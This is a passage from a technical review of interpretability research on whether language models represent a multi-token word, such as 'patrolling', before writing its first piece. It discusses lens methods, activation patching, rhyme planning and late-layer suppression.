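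The model could then predict some of these words in one step. On Arabic Wikipedia, it chose the new token in 40.2 per cent of the places where an added word came next, while the original model chose the word's first piece in 41.3 per cent. The corresponding figures on English Wikipedia were 17.1 and 32.2 per cent. New entries made by averaging the vectors of a word's pieces did worse, at 11.7 per cent in Arabic and 7.1 per cent in English.

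So the vector from which the model predicts the next token often matches a direction derived from reading the whole word, as one would expect if reading and writing used related representations. But the correction matrices were trained on this kind of prediction, and a new row could succeed partly because it resembles the row for the word's first piece. The test also used only the final vector, which combines the outputs of all the layers, so it cannot show whether the middle layers represented the word before the late layers raised the score of its first piece.

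## Whether the whole word is present before its first piece is written

Words that share a first piece can help test whether the whole word is present before that piece is written. In the invented example about guards, "patrolling" and "patronising" both begin with "pat", so the score of "pat" cannot distinguish them. If the vector at "were" does distinguish them, it contains more than the score of the next token. That alone would not show that the model has selected a word. The vector also contains information about the sentence's topic, and once "pat" is in the text, that information would favour "rolling" even if the model had never represented "patrolling". It therefore matters whether an experiment only decodes the later pieces from a vector, or changes the vector and checks what the model writes.

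### Reading the token after next

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, tested how much information a single vector contains about tokens beyond the next one. They took vectors from GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, at positions in ordinary text where it predicted the next token correctly. In their example, the text ends with "Madison Square Garden is located in", and the model then writes "New York". The task is to recover "York" from the vector at "in".

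Their simplest method trains a linear map from that vector to the token after next. The others copy the vector into an unrelated prompt, such as a request to say more about something, much as Patchscopes does. Ordinary prompts mostly did worse than the linear maps, so the researchers also trained a prompt of ten artificial vectors for each layer. With these prompts, accuracy for the token after next exceeded 48 per cent at the best layers, compared with 20.1 per cent for a baseline built from counts of token pairs.

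The model reached the 48 per cent figure with help from the prompt, which also contained the token in between. When the model had to produce "York", it had already received "New". The result shows that the earlier vector helps to choose the second token once the first is known, which is roughly the situation after "pat". The linear maps were not given the first token, and at layer 14 they were right only about a quarter of the time for most types of text.

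With the trained prompts, accuracy for the token after next peaked in the middle layers, while accuracy for the next token peaked at the last layer. This could mean that late layers narrow a broader representation down to the next token, but it could also result from a limit of the test. The position that predicts "York" can read the copied vector only through attention in the layers after the patch, and a late patch leaves few of them. The late vectors may therefore still contain information that the test can't detect.

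Accuracy for the token after next also rose with the model's confidence in the next token, from 26 per cent when that confidence was below 30 per cent to 95 per cent when it was above 90 per cent. So the second token is hardest to decode when many words are plausible, which is also when a shared first piece can gain the most probability from the words that begin with it.

*Future Lens* provides little evidence about pieces of a single word. Only 18.1 per cent of the tokens two steps ahead were lowercase tokens without a leading space, the type most likely to continue a word, and Pal and colleagues did not report accuracy for them separately. For names of several tokens, accuracy was 44 per cent, similar to the overall rate or slightly below it. The patches decode information in an unrelated text, so they do not test whether GPT-J uses that information in the original sentence.

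*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also decodes a model's vectors without intervening on them. It compresses the vectors into a small set of codes and measures how much information the codes for a prompt contain about the codes for later tokens. On a synthetic path-finding task, the prompt's codes contained more information about the second intermediate point on the path than the first. Models can apparently have more information about a later output than an earlier one, at least where the end of the path is easier to infer than its beginning. The outputs in these tasks were not pieces of words.

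### How Concept Lens works

Gong and colleagues designed Concept Lens to read out whole concepts that take several tokens. In their main example, the model has to name the boundary around an object whose gravity is strong enough to trap light. The answer is "event horizon", and to reach it the model should first infer "black hole". At layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, the J-lens, which scores tokens by their average effect on later output, ranked "black" eighth, but "black" could also stand for "black coffee".

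The method first collects candidates. It draws possible first tokens from the top 100 entries of the J-lens and puts each one into a prompt that also contains the original question. The model then completes the token into a concept of up to four tokens. At most 25 candidates remain for each layer.

Next, the method derives a vector for each candidate. A new prompt tells the model to remember a concept, names the candidate, and then states that Paris is the capital of France. The sentence about Paris is always the same, so any differences between the vectors at its tokens come from the candidate. With $h_t(C)$ for the vector at position $t$ of that sentence after candidate $C$, the candidate's vector is

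$$v_C = \sum_t \alpha_t \left(h_t(C) - \mu_t\right)$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average vector at that position for 300 single-token words. The weights $\alpha_t$ are largest at positions where the vectors for those words best match their J-lens directions.

Finally, the method compares the candidate's vector with the original vector $h$ from the question about gravity. If the two come from different layers, it first converts $v_C$ to the layer of $h$. Both then pass through the J-lens matrix $J$ and the final normalization:

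$$\mathrm{score}(C) \propto \cos\left(\mathrm{Norm}(J v_C),\ \mathrm{Norm}(J h)\right)$$

Every token in the vocabulary gets a score on the same scale from its row of the unembedding matrix, so "black hole" is ranked against "black" and all other tokens. In this example, "black hole" ranked first. A second version of the method uses the R-lens matrix in place of $J$.

The vector for "black hole" comes from a prompt that contains the phrase, while $h$ comes from a text that doesn't. A high score suggests that the model represents the concept similarly whether it has read the phrase or inferred the concept from context.

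To check the candidate vectors, Gong and colleagues took 500 words that are single tokens in all five of their models and split each in two, for example "airport" into "air" and "port". They derived a vector from the pieces and looked for the closest match among the J-lens directions of the 500 unsplit words. The closest match was the right word in 98.0 to 99.8 per cent of cases. This is good evidence that the vectors identify words the model has just read. Like the other work on detokenization, it does not show what the model represents before it writes a word.

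One baseline in that test used a vector for the first piece alone, such as "air". It picked out the right word in 29.0 to 58.2 per cent of cases, compared with 0.2 per cent for guessing. By this measure, many words resemble the token that spells their beginning, even though the tokenizer never splits them there. The resemblance may come from meaning, as it probably does for "air" and "airport". It could help explain why a first piece sometimes ranks high when the model is about to write a word that has its own token.

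### Recognising a concept and finding it

For the main test, Gong and colleagues used 2,400 prompts in 1,200 pairs. Each prompt describes a concept without naming it and asks for one of its properties. The two prompts in a pair ask for the same property of different concepts. GPT-5.5 wrote the prompts, and the researchers filtered them. They counted a success if the right concept ranked in the top ten at any layer in a broad middle range, which was 26 to 52 layers wide, depending on the model.

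On average across five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, the J-lens version succeeded on 36.6 per cent of prompts and the R-lens version on 54.5 per cent. The template lens succeeded on 21.7 per cent, but its fixed list contained only 25.7 per cent of the targets. The table gives the R-lens results with and without help in finding the candidate.

| Model | Target among its own candidates | Top ten with its own candidates | Top ten with the target supplied |
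|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.6% | 61.9% | 95.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 60.8% | 52.6% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 65.6% | 55.7% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 43.0% | 40.3% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.5% | 61.8% | 81.8% |

When researchers already suspect that a model represents a particular concept, such as "black hole", Concept Lens can usually support that suspicion. It is much less reliable for finding concepts they don't already suspect, missing the target on 38 to 60 per cent of prompts.

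A correct candidate is also weak evidence about the vector, because the model sees the original question when it proposes candidates. Without a clue from the lens, the models still proposed the target for 43.0 to 70.6 per cent of prompts. Qwen3.6-27B proposed it more often without the clue (61.7 per cent) than with it (43.0 per cent).

In the scoring step too, the text alone is often sufficient to rank the target highly. Gong and colleagues compared their vector score with a ranking of candidates by their likelihood as continuations, using prompts for which the model had proposed the target without being given a clue. In Llama-3.3-70B, the target reached the top ten in 90.0 per cent of cases with the vector score and 88.1 per cent with likelihood. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 98.3 and 70.6 per cent. The comparison favoured the vector score, which counted the best result from many layers,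 while likelihood gives only one ranking.

Exchanging the vectors of paired prompts gives better evidence that the score depends on the vector. Gong and colleagues kept the candidates and their vectors fixed, and used only pairs where the method had found both targets, which left 98 to 204 pairs per model. With the right vectors, each prompt's own concept scored higher than its partner's for both prompts in 85.5 to 98.5 per cent of pairs. When they scored each prompt's candidates against the partner's vector instead, the share of targets in the top ten fell from 71.1 to 0.7 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, and fell steeply in the other models. The exchange changes only the input to the lens and leaves the model's own run as it was, so this is still a test of decoding.

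Chance cannot explain the success rates, since a random ranking succeeded on less than 0.1 per cent of prompts under the same rule of counting the best layer. But that rule is generous, because a concept that is readable in one of 52 layers may be unreadable in most of them. At layer 44 of Qwen3.6-27B, the J-lens version succeeded on 1.1 per cent of prompts and the R-lens version on 2.8 per cent. Gong and colleagues note that first tokens become widely readable in that model only around layers 50 to 60, so another layer would probably have given higher rates.

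The wording of the prompt also mattered. When the researchers rephrased 1,518 of the prompts as questions or instructions that asked for only the answer, the J-lens version's success rate in Qwen3-14B was at most 4.2 per cent. They suggest that the model may not consistently form the intermediate concept under these wordings. They also acknowledge that a prompt can imply a concept without the model representing it, so either the lens or the model may be responsible for a failure.

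### Concepts that share a first token

Gong and colleagues found that both concepts begin with the same token in 37 of their 1,200 pairs. They counted a pair as correct only if each prompt's vector scored its own concept above the other. The first token's direction cannot separate these 37 pairs, because it is the same for both concepts.

Concept Lens separated 22 of the 37 pairs in Llama-3.1-8B, 26 in Gemma-3-12B, 19 in Qwen3-14B, 26 in Qwen3.6-27B and 25 in Llama-3.3-70B. When the researchers shuffled the candidate vectors to match them with the wrong concepts, the method separated only 4 to 6 pairs in the three smaller models. So these models often have information about a concept beyond its first token before they write the answer. The method still failed on 11 to 18 pairs per model, at layers chosen because earlier checks had shown a clear signal there. All these layers were at least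 three quarters of the way through the model.

Another control averaged the directions of all the tokens in a concept, ignoring their order. It separated 18 pairs in Llama-3.1-8B, nearly as many as Concept Lens, but only 7 in each of the other two smaller models. For the two largest models, the researchers report this control only for pairs that Concept Lens had separated, and it separated 14 of 26 and 17 of 25. So in some models, much of the distinction may come from the later tokens individually. A vector that favours both "black" and "hole" would separate "black hole" from "black coffee" even if the model had no representation of the phrase as a unit.

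The difference in topic is a larger problem for the question of planning. A prompt about gravity and light differs from one about a hot drink in far more than the intended concept, and a vector that contained only the topic of astronomy would match "black hole" better than "black coffee". The test shows that the vectors contain more than a score for the first token, but the model could still be pooling the probability of many words on that token and using the topic to choose the next token. Ruling this out would require two concepts that share a topic as well as a first token, such as two illnesses whose names start with the same token.

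Most of the benchmark's targets are also phrases of two to four words. The other 36.5 per cent are single words written in several tokens, such as "blackmail". The main success rates combine the two groups. Phrases are a useful comparison, but "black" is related in meaning to "black hole", whereas "pat" is unrelated to "patrolling".

### Swapping one concept for another

Gong and colleagues also changed the vectors while the model was running. In several layers at once, they removed the direction of a prompt's own concept at the last twelve positions and added the direction of its partner's concept at the last two to four. If the model uses the concept to reach its answer, this change should shift its prediction towards the partner prompt's answer. They counted a swap as clean when the partner's answer entered the model's top ten predictions and the original answer dropped out.

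Between 15.7 and 59.4 per cent of the trials gave a clean swap, depending on the model and the lens, compared with 0.8 to 1.6 per cent for random directions of the same strength. The random control only added a direction without removing one, so the fairest comparison is with trials that added the partner's direction and left the original concept in place. These gave clean swaps 6.8 to 54.9 per cent of the time, still well above the control. Qwen3.6-27B had the lowest rates and Llama-3.3-70B the highest.

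Removing the original concept without adding another left the original answer in the top ten in only 30 to 43 per cent of trials, and rarely brought in the partner's answer. There is no matching control that removed a random direction, so part of this drop could be general damage to the model's computation.

The swaps are the strongest evidence in the study because they show that the concept directions affect the answer. They are also the clearest sign that the study isn't about spelling. In the example, the model uses the concept "black hole" to get to "event horizon" without ever writing "black hole". Similarly, the swap between Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed an answer about nationality. A model could depend heavily on such intermediate concepts and still predict the pieces of each word directly from the context.

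Some of the other readings are phrases that describe the situation, and the model gave no sign of being about to write them. Llama-3.1-8B answered "Noor is the youngest" to both a consistent logic puzzle and a version with contradictory statements, but the top reading for the contradictory version was a phrase about the contradiction. In another pair of prompts, "humour or irony" ranked third when a remark was sarcastic and 4,930th when it was sincere.

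The J-lens reading of "black" before "event horizon" is probably similar to the "blackmail" case in Sonnet 4.5, where the lens could show only the first token of the concept. That limitation does not explain cases where a first piece keeps a high probability in the final output.

### Planned rhymes

To count as planned, a word should influence what the model writes before it. Rhyming poems can test this because a line has to lead up to its last word. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes couplets. They approximated the model with a second network whose units, called features, are easier to interpret. They used this network to form hypotheses, which they tested by intervening in the original model.

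One couplet began with a line ending in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. These features also contributed to choosing "like" in the middle of the line, which set up the comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model changed its wording to lead up to "habit" instead.

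In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. The model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time, and often wrote a different sentence leading up to it. For the "rabbit" couplet, the same kind of intervention had an effect only at the line break. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their second network may have missed some of the features.

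*What's the Plan?* extends this work to many models with a simpler method, steering, which adds a vector to the model's state. It reports that steering can change the rhyme a model produces (such as "-ight") and its answer to a question (such as "whale"). Many words end in "-ight", so a model could plan the sound of a line's ending without having chosen the word.

These experiments address the question more directly than the concept swaps do, because the model writes the word it represents. They show that a language model can have a particular word available several tokens in advance and choose earlier tokens to suit it. A model might likewise choose "pat" because "patrolling" is already available. But in the experiments, the planned word ended a line, and the earlier tokens were other words that had to make sense before it. The tokenizer alone determines that "pat" comes before "rolling"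 in "patrolling". Rhyme also gives a model a stronger reason to settle on a word early than most sentences do.

### A test within one word

A direct test would apply the same kind of intervention to words that share a first piece. The prompt would lead the model to "patrolling", for instance by defining it. Just before the model writes "pat", researchers would replace the direction for "patrolling" with the one for "patronising" and make no later changes. Both words start with "pat", so the model should still write that piece. If the earlier vector contained a choice of word and the model used it, the next piece should change from "rolling" to "ron".

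Neither the concept swaps nor the rhyme experiments do this. *Future Lens* has the most similar design. It supplies the first token and checks whether an earlier vector helps produce the second. But it copies the vector into a text with no relevant content, so the model has little other information to use.

In the original text, the model can also attend to the definition again at "pat" and work out "rolling" from it. If it still wrote "patrolling" after the swap, it might never have represented the whole word before writing "pat", or the definition might have outweighed the changed vector. Removing the definition's influence at "pat", for example by blocking attention to it, would help distinguish these cases.

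A change from "rolling" to "ron" would be easier to interpret, as long as random directions and directions for unrelated words did not produce it. A further swap with a word such as "sleeping" would test whether the first piece changes, as retokenization predicts.

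## What the last layers change in a prediction

The three explanations make different predictions about the last layers before a model writes "patrolling". If retokenization is the cause, related whole-word tokens, such as "guard", should rank highest first, and "pat" should then overtake them. If "pat" collects the probability of many words, its probability should rise along with that of the words that begin with it, and no whole-word token has to rank highest beforehand. If the reading method produces the late shift, the shift should shrink or disappear with a better lens.

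### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, measured without a lens how much models depend on each layer. They either deleted a single layer, so the residual stream skipped it, or swapped two neighbouring layers, so the later one ran first. They repeated this throughout four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, using a million tokens of text, and compared the predictions with those of the intact models.

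Models with one layer deleted or two swapped kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original accuracy overall, but the damage depended on depth. Middle layers mattered least, and swapping two of them did less harm than deleting one. Deleting or swapping the first layer ruined the predictions. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in Pythia but left the predictions of GPT-2 models largely intact. In an earlier deletion test, Belrose and colleagues found that only the first layer was crucial, so the evidence on the last layer is mixed.

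These results do not rule out retokenization. A model that converts words in one particular late layer should fail without that layer, but accuracy over all tokens is too coarse to show such a failure. Suppose one token in ten is the first piece of a word, and deleting a layer makes the model mispredict every first piece but doesn't affect its other predictions. If the model was equally accurate on all tokens beforehand, it would still keep 90 per cent of its accuracy, well within the reported range. The test would be much more useful if researchers scored first pieces, continuation pieces and whole words separately.

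### Four proposed stages

Based on these experiments and several other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose that models work in four stages. They stress that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy and that more than one stage can occur at once.

| Stage | Rough position | Proposed role | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Predictions collapse without the first layer; attention favours nearby tokens |
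| Feature engineering | Rest of the first half | Build up meaning from the context | Probes improve, but logit-lens predictions barely do |
| Prediction ensembling | From about the midpoint | Turn meaning into candidates for the next token | Prediction neurons appear; lens readings approach the output |
| Residual sharpening | Last few layers | Remove features that add noise to the prediction | Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons |

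Prediction and suppression neurons are identified by how their output weights affect the tokens' logits. Prediction neurons strongly raise the logits of a few tokens and have little effect on the rest, while suppression neurons strongly lower the logits of a few. Prediction neurons are most common at about 85 per cent of the model's depth and become rarer after that. Suppression neurons are most common in the last few layers. In Microsoft's Phi models, prediction and suppression neurons reach nearly 15 and 25 per cent of the neurons in a layer, respectively, several times the density in GPT-2 or Pythia.

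The late stages are not the same as retokenization, because a model has to turn meaning into a next token for every word, while retokenization concerns only words without a token of their own. Lad and colleagues did not separate the first pieces of words from whole words, and they acknowledge that averaging over many tokens may hide what happens to particular kinds of token.

They speculate that the second half of a model mirrors the first, and they cite the work that described the late neuron for "stragglers". In their summary of that work, early layers break words down and later layers rebuild them, which is roughly the reverse of what it proposed. They leave the question to future research.

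The word piece they studied most closely is "ing". They trained linear probes on the activations of prediction and suppression neurons to predict whether "ing" would come next. Groups of neurons did better than any single neuron, and groups of prediction neurons sometimes did better than the model's own top prediction, so information about this piece seems to be spread over many neurons. But "ing" is a common grammatical ending that usually continues a word already begun, so the result is little help in explaining how a model chooses a word's first piece. The probes also show only that the activations correlate with "ing", and don't test whether they cause it.

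### How suppression can raise a first piece

Suppression neurons can also bring a first piece to the top late in the model, by lowering the tokens above it. In an invented example, "guard" has a logit of 6 and "pat" has a logit of 5. If we ignore all other tokens, "pat" has a probability of 27 per cent. If a late layer lowers the logit of "guard" by 2 and leaves "pat" unchanged, the probability of "pat" rises to 73 per cent. A plot of top tokens would show a first piece replacing a whole word, as it could if the layer had raised "pat" directly. Plotting the logits of both tokens would help to distinguish the two cases.

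Late layers can also make a prediction less certain. In Pythia models, the entropy of the lens readings sometimes rises in the final layers, which Lad and colleagues interpret as a correction of overconfident predictions. If earlier layers had put too much probability on a single whole-word token, this correction could raise the probability of a first piece shared by many words. The probability of "pat" would then move closer to the combined probability of the words that start with it, without any conversion.

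Suppression does not always improve the prediction. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, found that when models count a letter in a word, components in the last two layers can lower the score of the correct count. Most of the evidence comes from the logit lens, and activation patching supports the finding only weakly.

### When the concept and the spelling come apart

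In English text, it is hard to tell whether a late change in the top token reflects a new choice of word or only a different way of writing the same word. Translation makes the two easier to tell apart, because the concept can stay fixed while the tokens change.

In translation prompts from Wendler and colleagues, Llama-2-70B's prediction changed from the English word to the Chinese one after layer 70 of 80. They suggest that the middle layers represent concepts, which lie closer to English tokens than to those of other languages, and that the last layers map each concept to a token in the target language.

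To support this, they measured how much of a vector bears on the next token at all. With $u_t$ for the row of token $t$ in the unembedding matrix, they define the squared "token energy" of a vector $h$ as

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\mathrm{mean}_{t}\,\cos^2(h, u_t)}{\mathrm{mean}_{s,t}\,\cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

A value of 1 would mean that $h$ is as close to the tokens' rows as a random row is. The energy stayed around 20 per cent until layer 70, then rose to about 30 per cent as Chinese replaced English. Most of the content of a middle-layer vector therefore has little effect on a logit-lens reading. That content could include a representation of "patrolling" that the lens cannot show.

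All the Chinese words in this test had their own token, so the model had nothing to split when it switched from English to Chinese, though the switch resembles retokenization. The last layers apparently change which token expresses a concept even when spelling plays no part. A late shift from one token to another is therefore weak evidence that the model has a special step for breaking words into pieces.

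Most of the German and Russian test words take several tokens, and Wendler and colleagues counted any token that could start such a word as a prediction of it. The rising German curve therefore partly measures the probability of first pieces. Where it overtakes the English curve, a first piece often replaces a whole-word token, as one would expect from retokenization. However, the measure cannot show whether the model would have finished the word, and part of a short piece's probability may come from other words that begin with it.

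Which tokens are available may also explain part of the detour through English. When the task was to repeat a word, the probability of Chinese rose alongside that of English or even faster, while in the other languages English rose first. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour is less pronounced for languages with their own tokens. A logit-lens plot can show the English equivalent of a long German word as one token, but the German word only as pieces. The English lead might therefore partly reflect which words the lens can show as single tokens.

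The leading language also varies with training, so a late change of language is not a fixed step in producing a word. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) applied the logit lens to Aya-23-8B, a model trained on a balanced mix of languages. During translation from English to Chinese, several languages, including Japanese, appeared between layers 20 and 27, although English was still the strongest. In Llama-3.1-8B, English dominated until the final layers. In a version of Llama-2 adapted to Chinese, Chinese was already dominant in most layers. The adaptation added both Chinese training text and about 20,000 vocabulary tokens, so the comparison does not show which made the difference.

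### Latin letters before other scripts

Latin-letter spellings of words in other scripts are more relevant to word fragments, because the lens often shows them in pieces. *RomanLens* (Saji, Husain and colleagues, 2025) looked for such pieces while models translated words, repeated them or filled gaps in sentences. It used the last ten layers and the 0.1 threshold that Gurgurov and colleagues later adopted.

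The criterion for a match depended on how much of the word the model had written. At the first output token, the whole word in Latin letters counted, as did any piece that begins it, such as "push" for "pushpam", a Malayalam word for "flower". In the middle of the word, any piece of it counted. At the last token, the whole word or any piece that ends it counted.

When Google's Gemma-2-9B translated from English into most languages, the share of matches in a given layer ranged from 0 to 1 per cent at the first token and from 0 to 20 per cent at the last. Chinese did not show this difference. The looser rule for the middle of a word cannot explain the difference, because the rules for the first and last tokens accept similar numbers of pieces.

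So the Latin-letter pieces hardly ever appear just before a word, where a first piece most needs explaining. They become common once the model has written most of the word and fewer continuations are possible. Saji and colleagues suggest that the model then settles on its prediction in an earlier layer, and that the prediction appears in Latin letters until the last layers convert it to the right script. They also compared asking for the translation in Latin letters with asking for it in the language's own script, and the Latin version appeared one or two layers earlier. This fits their suggestion, but it is also a logit-lens result.

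In the "tiger" plot from Gurgurov and colleagues, the pieces "ka", "adu" and "va" each appeared where the model was about to write the Devanagari characters for the same sounds, so they differ from the right output only in script. They could be a step towards that output. Alternatively, the rows for "ka" and its Devanagari counterpart might be similar enough for both to score high before the model settles on one script.

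Token availability also complicates these readings. Gurgurov and colleagues used Llama-2-13B for the plot because its tokenizer has single tokens for Devanagari characters. Llama-3 splits these characters into bytes, which makes its plots much harder to read. Some Latin-letter pieces in their Llama-3.1-8B results may therefore stand out because they are readable, while the correct output at that step is only part of a character.

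### What the script interventions test

The interventions in *The Latin Substrate* address a different question, how a model chooses between scripts. To find the attention heads involved, Gurgurov and colleagues measured the change in what they call the script margin:

$$m = \log \sum_{t \in V_{\text{native}}} e^{z_t} - \log \sum_{t \in V_{\text{Latin}}} e^{z_t}$$

Here $V_{\text{native}}$ contains every token that begins with a character of the native script, and $V_{\text{Latin}}$ every token that begins with a Latin letter. A patch that favours Devanagari tokens in general raises the margin, whether or not those tokens spell the right word.

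Patching five heads between layers 20 and 30 was enough to switch Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer model, from Latin letters to Devanagari. Patching only the top three mostly failed. When the researchers zeroed the output of the top ten heads on native-script prompts, the model switched to Latin letters in 20 per cent of cases. Doing the same on Latin-letter prompts never produced the native script. The researchers conclude that Latin letters are something like a default, which a small group of late heads can override.

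This is good causal evidence that late layers affect the form of a model's answer. It also suggests why Latin-letter pieces might appear in a plot before those heads have had their full effect. But it does not show that the model needs these pieces to write Devanagari. To test that, researchers could remove the directions for "ka", "adu" and "va" from the late layers and check whether the model still writes the correct word. If it does, the pieces would be a by-product of how the model represents the answer.

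### Why late patching copies the output

Activation patching near the output has a limit that applies to all three explanations. Suppose a researcher copies the vector after layer $j$ from a donor run into a recipient run, at the position where the model is about to predict a token. The recipient's logits become

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\Big(h_{\text{donor}}^{(j)} + \sum_{k=j+1}^{m} \tilde{u}^{(k)}\Big)$$

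where the updates $\tilde{u}^{(k)}$ depend on both the copied vector and the recipient's earlier text. The later the patch, the fewer updates are left. After the last layer there are none, and the recipient makes exactly the donor's prediction. If the donor was about to write "pat", the recipient will write "pat" too. It makes no difference whether "pat" ranked first because the model had converted "patrolling" or because it had combined the probability of several words.

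Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, studied words with two meanings, such as "trunk" in "The car trunk holds luggage" and "The tree trunk grows tall". They copied the vector at the ambiguous word from one sentence into the other and counted how many of the model's top ten next tokens then matched its top ten for the donor sentence. The table shows the average share of matching tokens for words with unrelated meanings. Where it gives a range, the range covers both directions of copying.

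| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.34 | 0.77–0.79 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28–0.34 | 0.73–0.78 | 0.95–0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.23–0.24 | 0.66–0.69 | 0.95 |

The early figures probably reflect almost no effect. Scott and colleagues used only pairs whose top predictions overlapped by less than 0.4 before patching, so a value around 0.3 is close to the starting point. Both sentences contain the same word, and after an early patch the remaining layers can still compute its meaning from the recipient's text. The late figures are close to what the formula guarantees. The middle layers are more informative because many updates remain, and these could still have used the recipient's text to restore the original meaning but mostly did not.

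According to the study, late vectors also should not be judged by how similar they look. In GPT-2 Small, the average cosine distance between the two uses of a word rose from 0.069 in the early layers to 0.215 in the middle ones, then fell to 0.167 in the late ones. Yet the predictions read from those vectors differed most in the late layers. Two late vectors can therefore point in similar directions and still yield different predictions, so a small change in direction near the output may be enough to put "pat" ahead of a whole word.

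### A patch that separates a word from its tokens

A more informative patch would use a donor and a recipient that need different tokens for the same content. Saji and colleagues do this for concepts, using a design adapted from Dumas and colleagues. The donor run translates "elephant" from German into Italian, and the recipient run translates "sun" from French into Hindi. The researcher copies the donor's vectors at the last token of the word to be translated into the same position in the recipient, from a chosen layer onwards. If the patch starts early enough, the recipient should produce the Hindi word for "elephant". Neither run would produce that word on its own, so the patch must have transferred the concept without the donor's Italian output.

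In this comparison, both donor and recipient translated into Italian, and the donor's source word appeared either in its native script or in Latin letters. The results were almost identical. This suggests that the model represents the concept in much the same way whichever script it reads, but the comparison does not test how the model splits the word it will write. The score added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the correct word or a synonym, so a success might reflect only a higher probability for a word's first piece.

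A test of spelling should use donor and recipient texts in which the same word would start with different tokens. In Llama-2, "patrolling" starts with "pat" after an opening bracket, instead of "_pat". Capital letters can create a similar difference. Researchers could copy the vector from just before "patrolling" in an ordinary sentence to the position of an opening bracket in a text where "sleeping" should come next.

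If the model represents the whole word before converting it into tokens, patching within some range of layers should make the recipient produce "patrolling" from the unmarked pieces that fit after a bracket. Patching in later layers should instead force the marked token "_pat", which does not belong there. The depth at which the result changes would show roughly where the conversion happens. Gupta and colleagues saw a comparable change when they copied the vector for a "positive" or "negative" answer into a multiple-choice question, although those answers were not pieces of one word.

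If the vector contains only a score for the next token, the patch should transfer "_pat" or nothing, whatever the layer. If it contains only the topic, the recipient should produce various words about guards. Researchers would have to score the whole word, because "pat" could also begin "patronising". "Rolling" after "pat" would be strong evidence that the copied vector identified the word, since nothing else in a text about sleeping makes "rolling" likely.

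## Whether a stem is predicted first and then split differently

On this hypothesis, the model first predicts a stem, and its late layers then replace the stem with the first piece of the inflected form, the form with a grammatical ending such as "-ing". For example, when the model is about to write "patrolling", an intermediate layer might favour "patrol" and a later layer might favour "pat". This is a special case of retokenization with an added claim about order. It applies only when the stem has its own token and the inflected form starts with a different one, which researchers would have to check for each tokenizer.

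For many words, the stem is already the correct next token, so no conversion is needed. *Vocab Diet* (Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz, 2025) gives the example of "walkable", which is split into "_walk" and "able". If "walk" ranks first in every late layer at the position before "walkable", the model is simply predicting the correct first token.

Even a clear switch from "patrol" to "pat" could have several explanations. If the vector already represented the whole word "patrolling", the logit lens might show "patrol" because it is the closest available token, and the model would never have predicted the stem by itself. "Patrol" could also be a competing prediction that fits the topic, which later layers suppress because it doesn't fit the grammar.

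### Stems that rise before an inflected form

Stems sometimes rank high before the model writes an inflected form. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) gave models prompts such as "Today I abandon. Yesterday I abandoned. Today I abolish. Yesterday I", where the next word should be "abolished". They applied the logit lens to six models, from the smallest GPT-2 to BLOOM with 176 billion parameters. In most of them, the present-tense verb rose in the rankings first, and the past-tense form overtook it about two thirds of the way through the layers.

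They removed all verbs whose two forms start with the same token, so words like "walkable" cannot explain the pattern. Some of the 1,567 remaining verbs may have past forms that the tokenizer splits at a different point, but the results don't show these verbs separately.

A bigger problem is that the prompt already contains the stem. Merullo and colleagues suspect that attention copies the verb from the prompt and that later layers change its form. In ordinary text, "patrolling" often appears without an earlier "patrol" to copy. The pattern also disappeared in a test on capital cities when the prompt included the answer, and plural nouns showed it only some of the time.

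In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) looked for the components behind this kind of change in Qwen2-0.5B, a small model trained on English and Chinese. Their prompts also gave the verb in the present tense and required the past tense. One group of late attention heads promoted several forms of the prompt's verb, along with related words. Another promoted past-tense verbs in general. When they disabled this second group, the correct past-tense verb kept roughly the same rank, but the matching present-tense verb rose by 83 places on average. These heads seem to work mainly by suppressing the uninflected verb.

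The MLPs in the last few layers also mattered. Without them, the model preferred the past form to the present one in 47.44 per cent of cases, down from 97.44 per cent and about the rate expected from guessing. In Chinese, where verbs have no past-tense form, removing them barely affected how often the right verb ranked first.

So late layers can determine which form of a verb is predicted after other components have promoted the verb itself. But all 62 verbs in this test were single tokens, so the model never had to split one. If "visit" and "visited" both already score high, lowering the score of "visit" is enough to make "visited" the top prediction. The fragment "pat" would benefit from a lower score for "patrol" only if something else had raised the score of "pat".

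A stem and a fragment can also rank high together without one turning into the other. In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) took GPT-J's vector for a base word such as "continue" from one of layers 3 to 9. They multiplied it by a matrix of average derivatives to estimate the final vector from which the model would predict a related form. Across 14 grammatical relations, this estimate gave the same top token as the model in 90 per cent of cases.

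For "continue", the three highest tokens were "continuation", "continu" and "contin". For "displace", they were "displacement", "displ" and "dis". The estimate replaces all the layers in between with one multiplication, so "continu" could not have become "continuation" in a later layer. A single vector can apparently give high scores to a whole word, its stem and a shorter piece at once, perhaps because their rows in the unembedding matrix are similar. A plot with "patrol" and "pat" close together could have the same cause.

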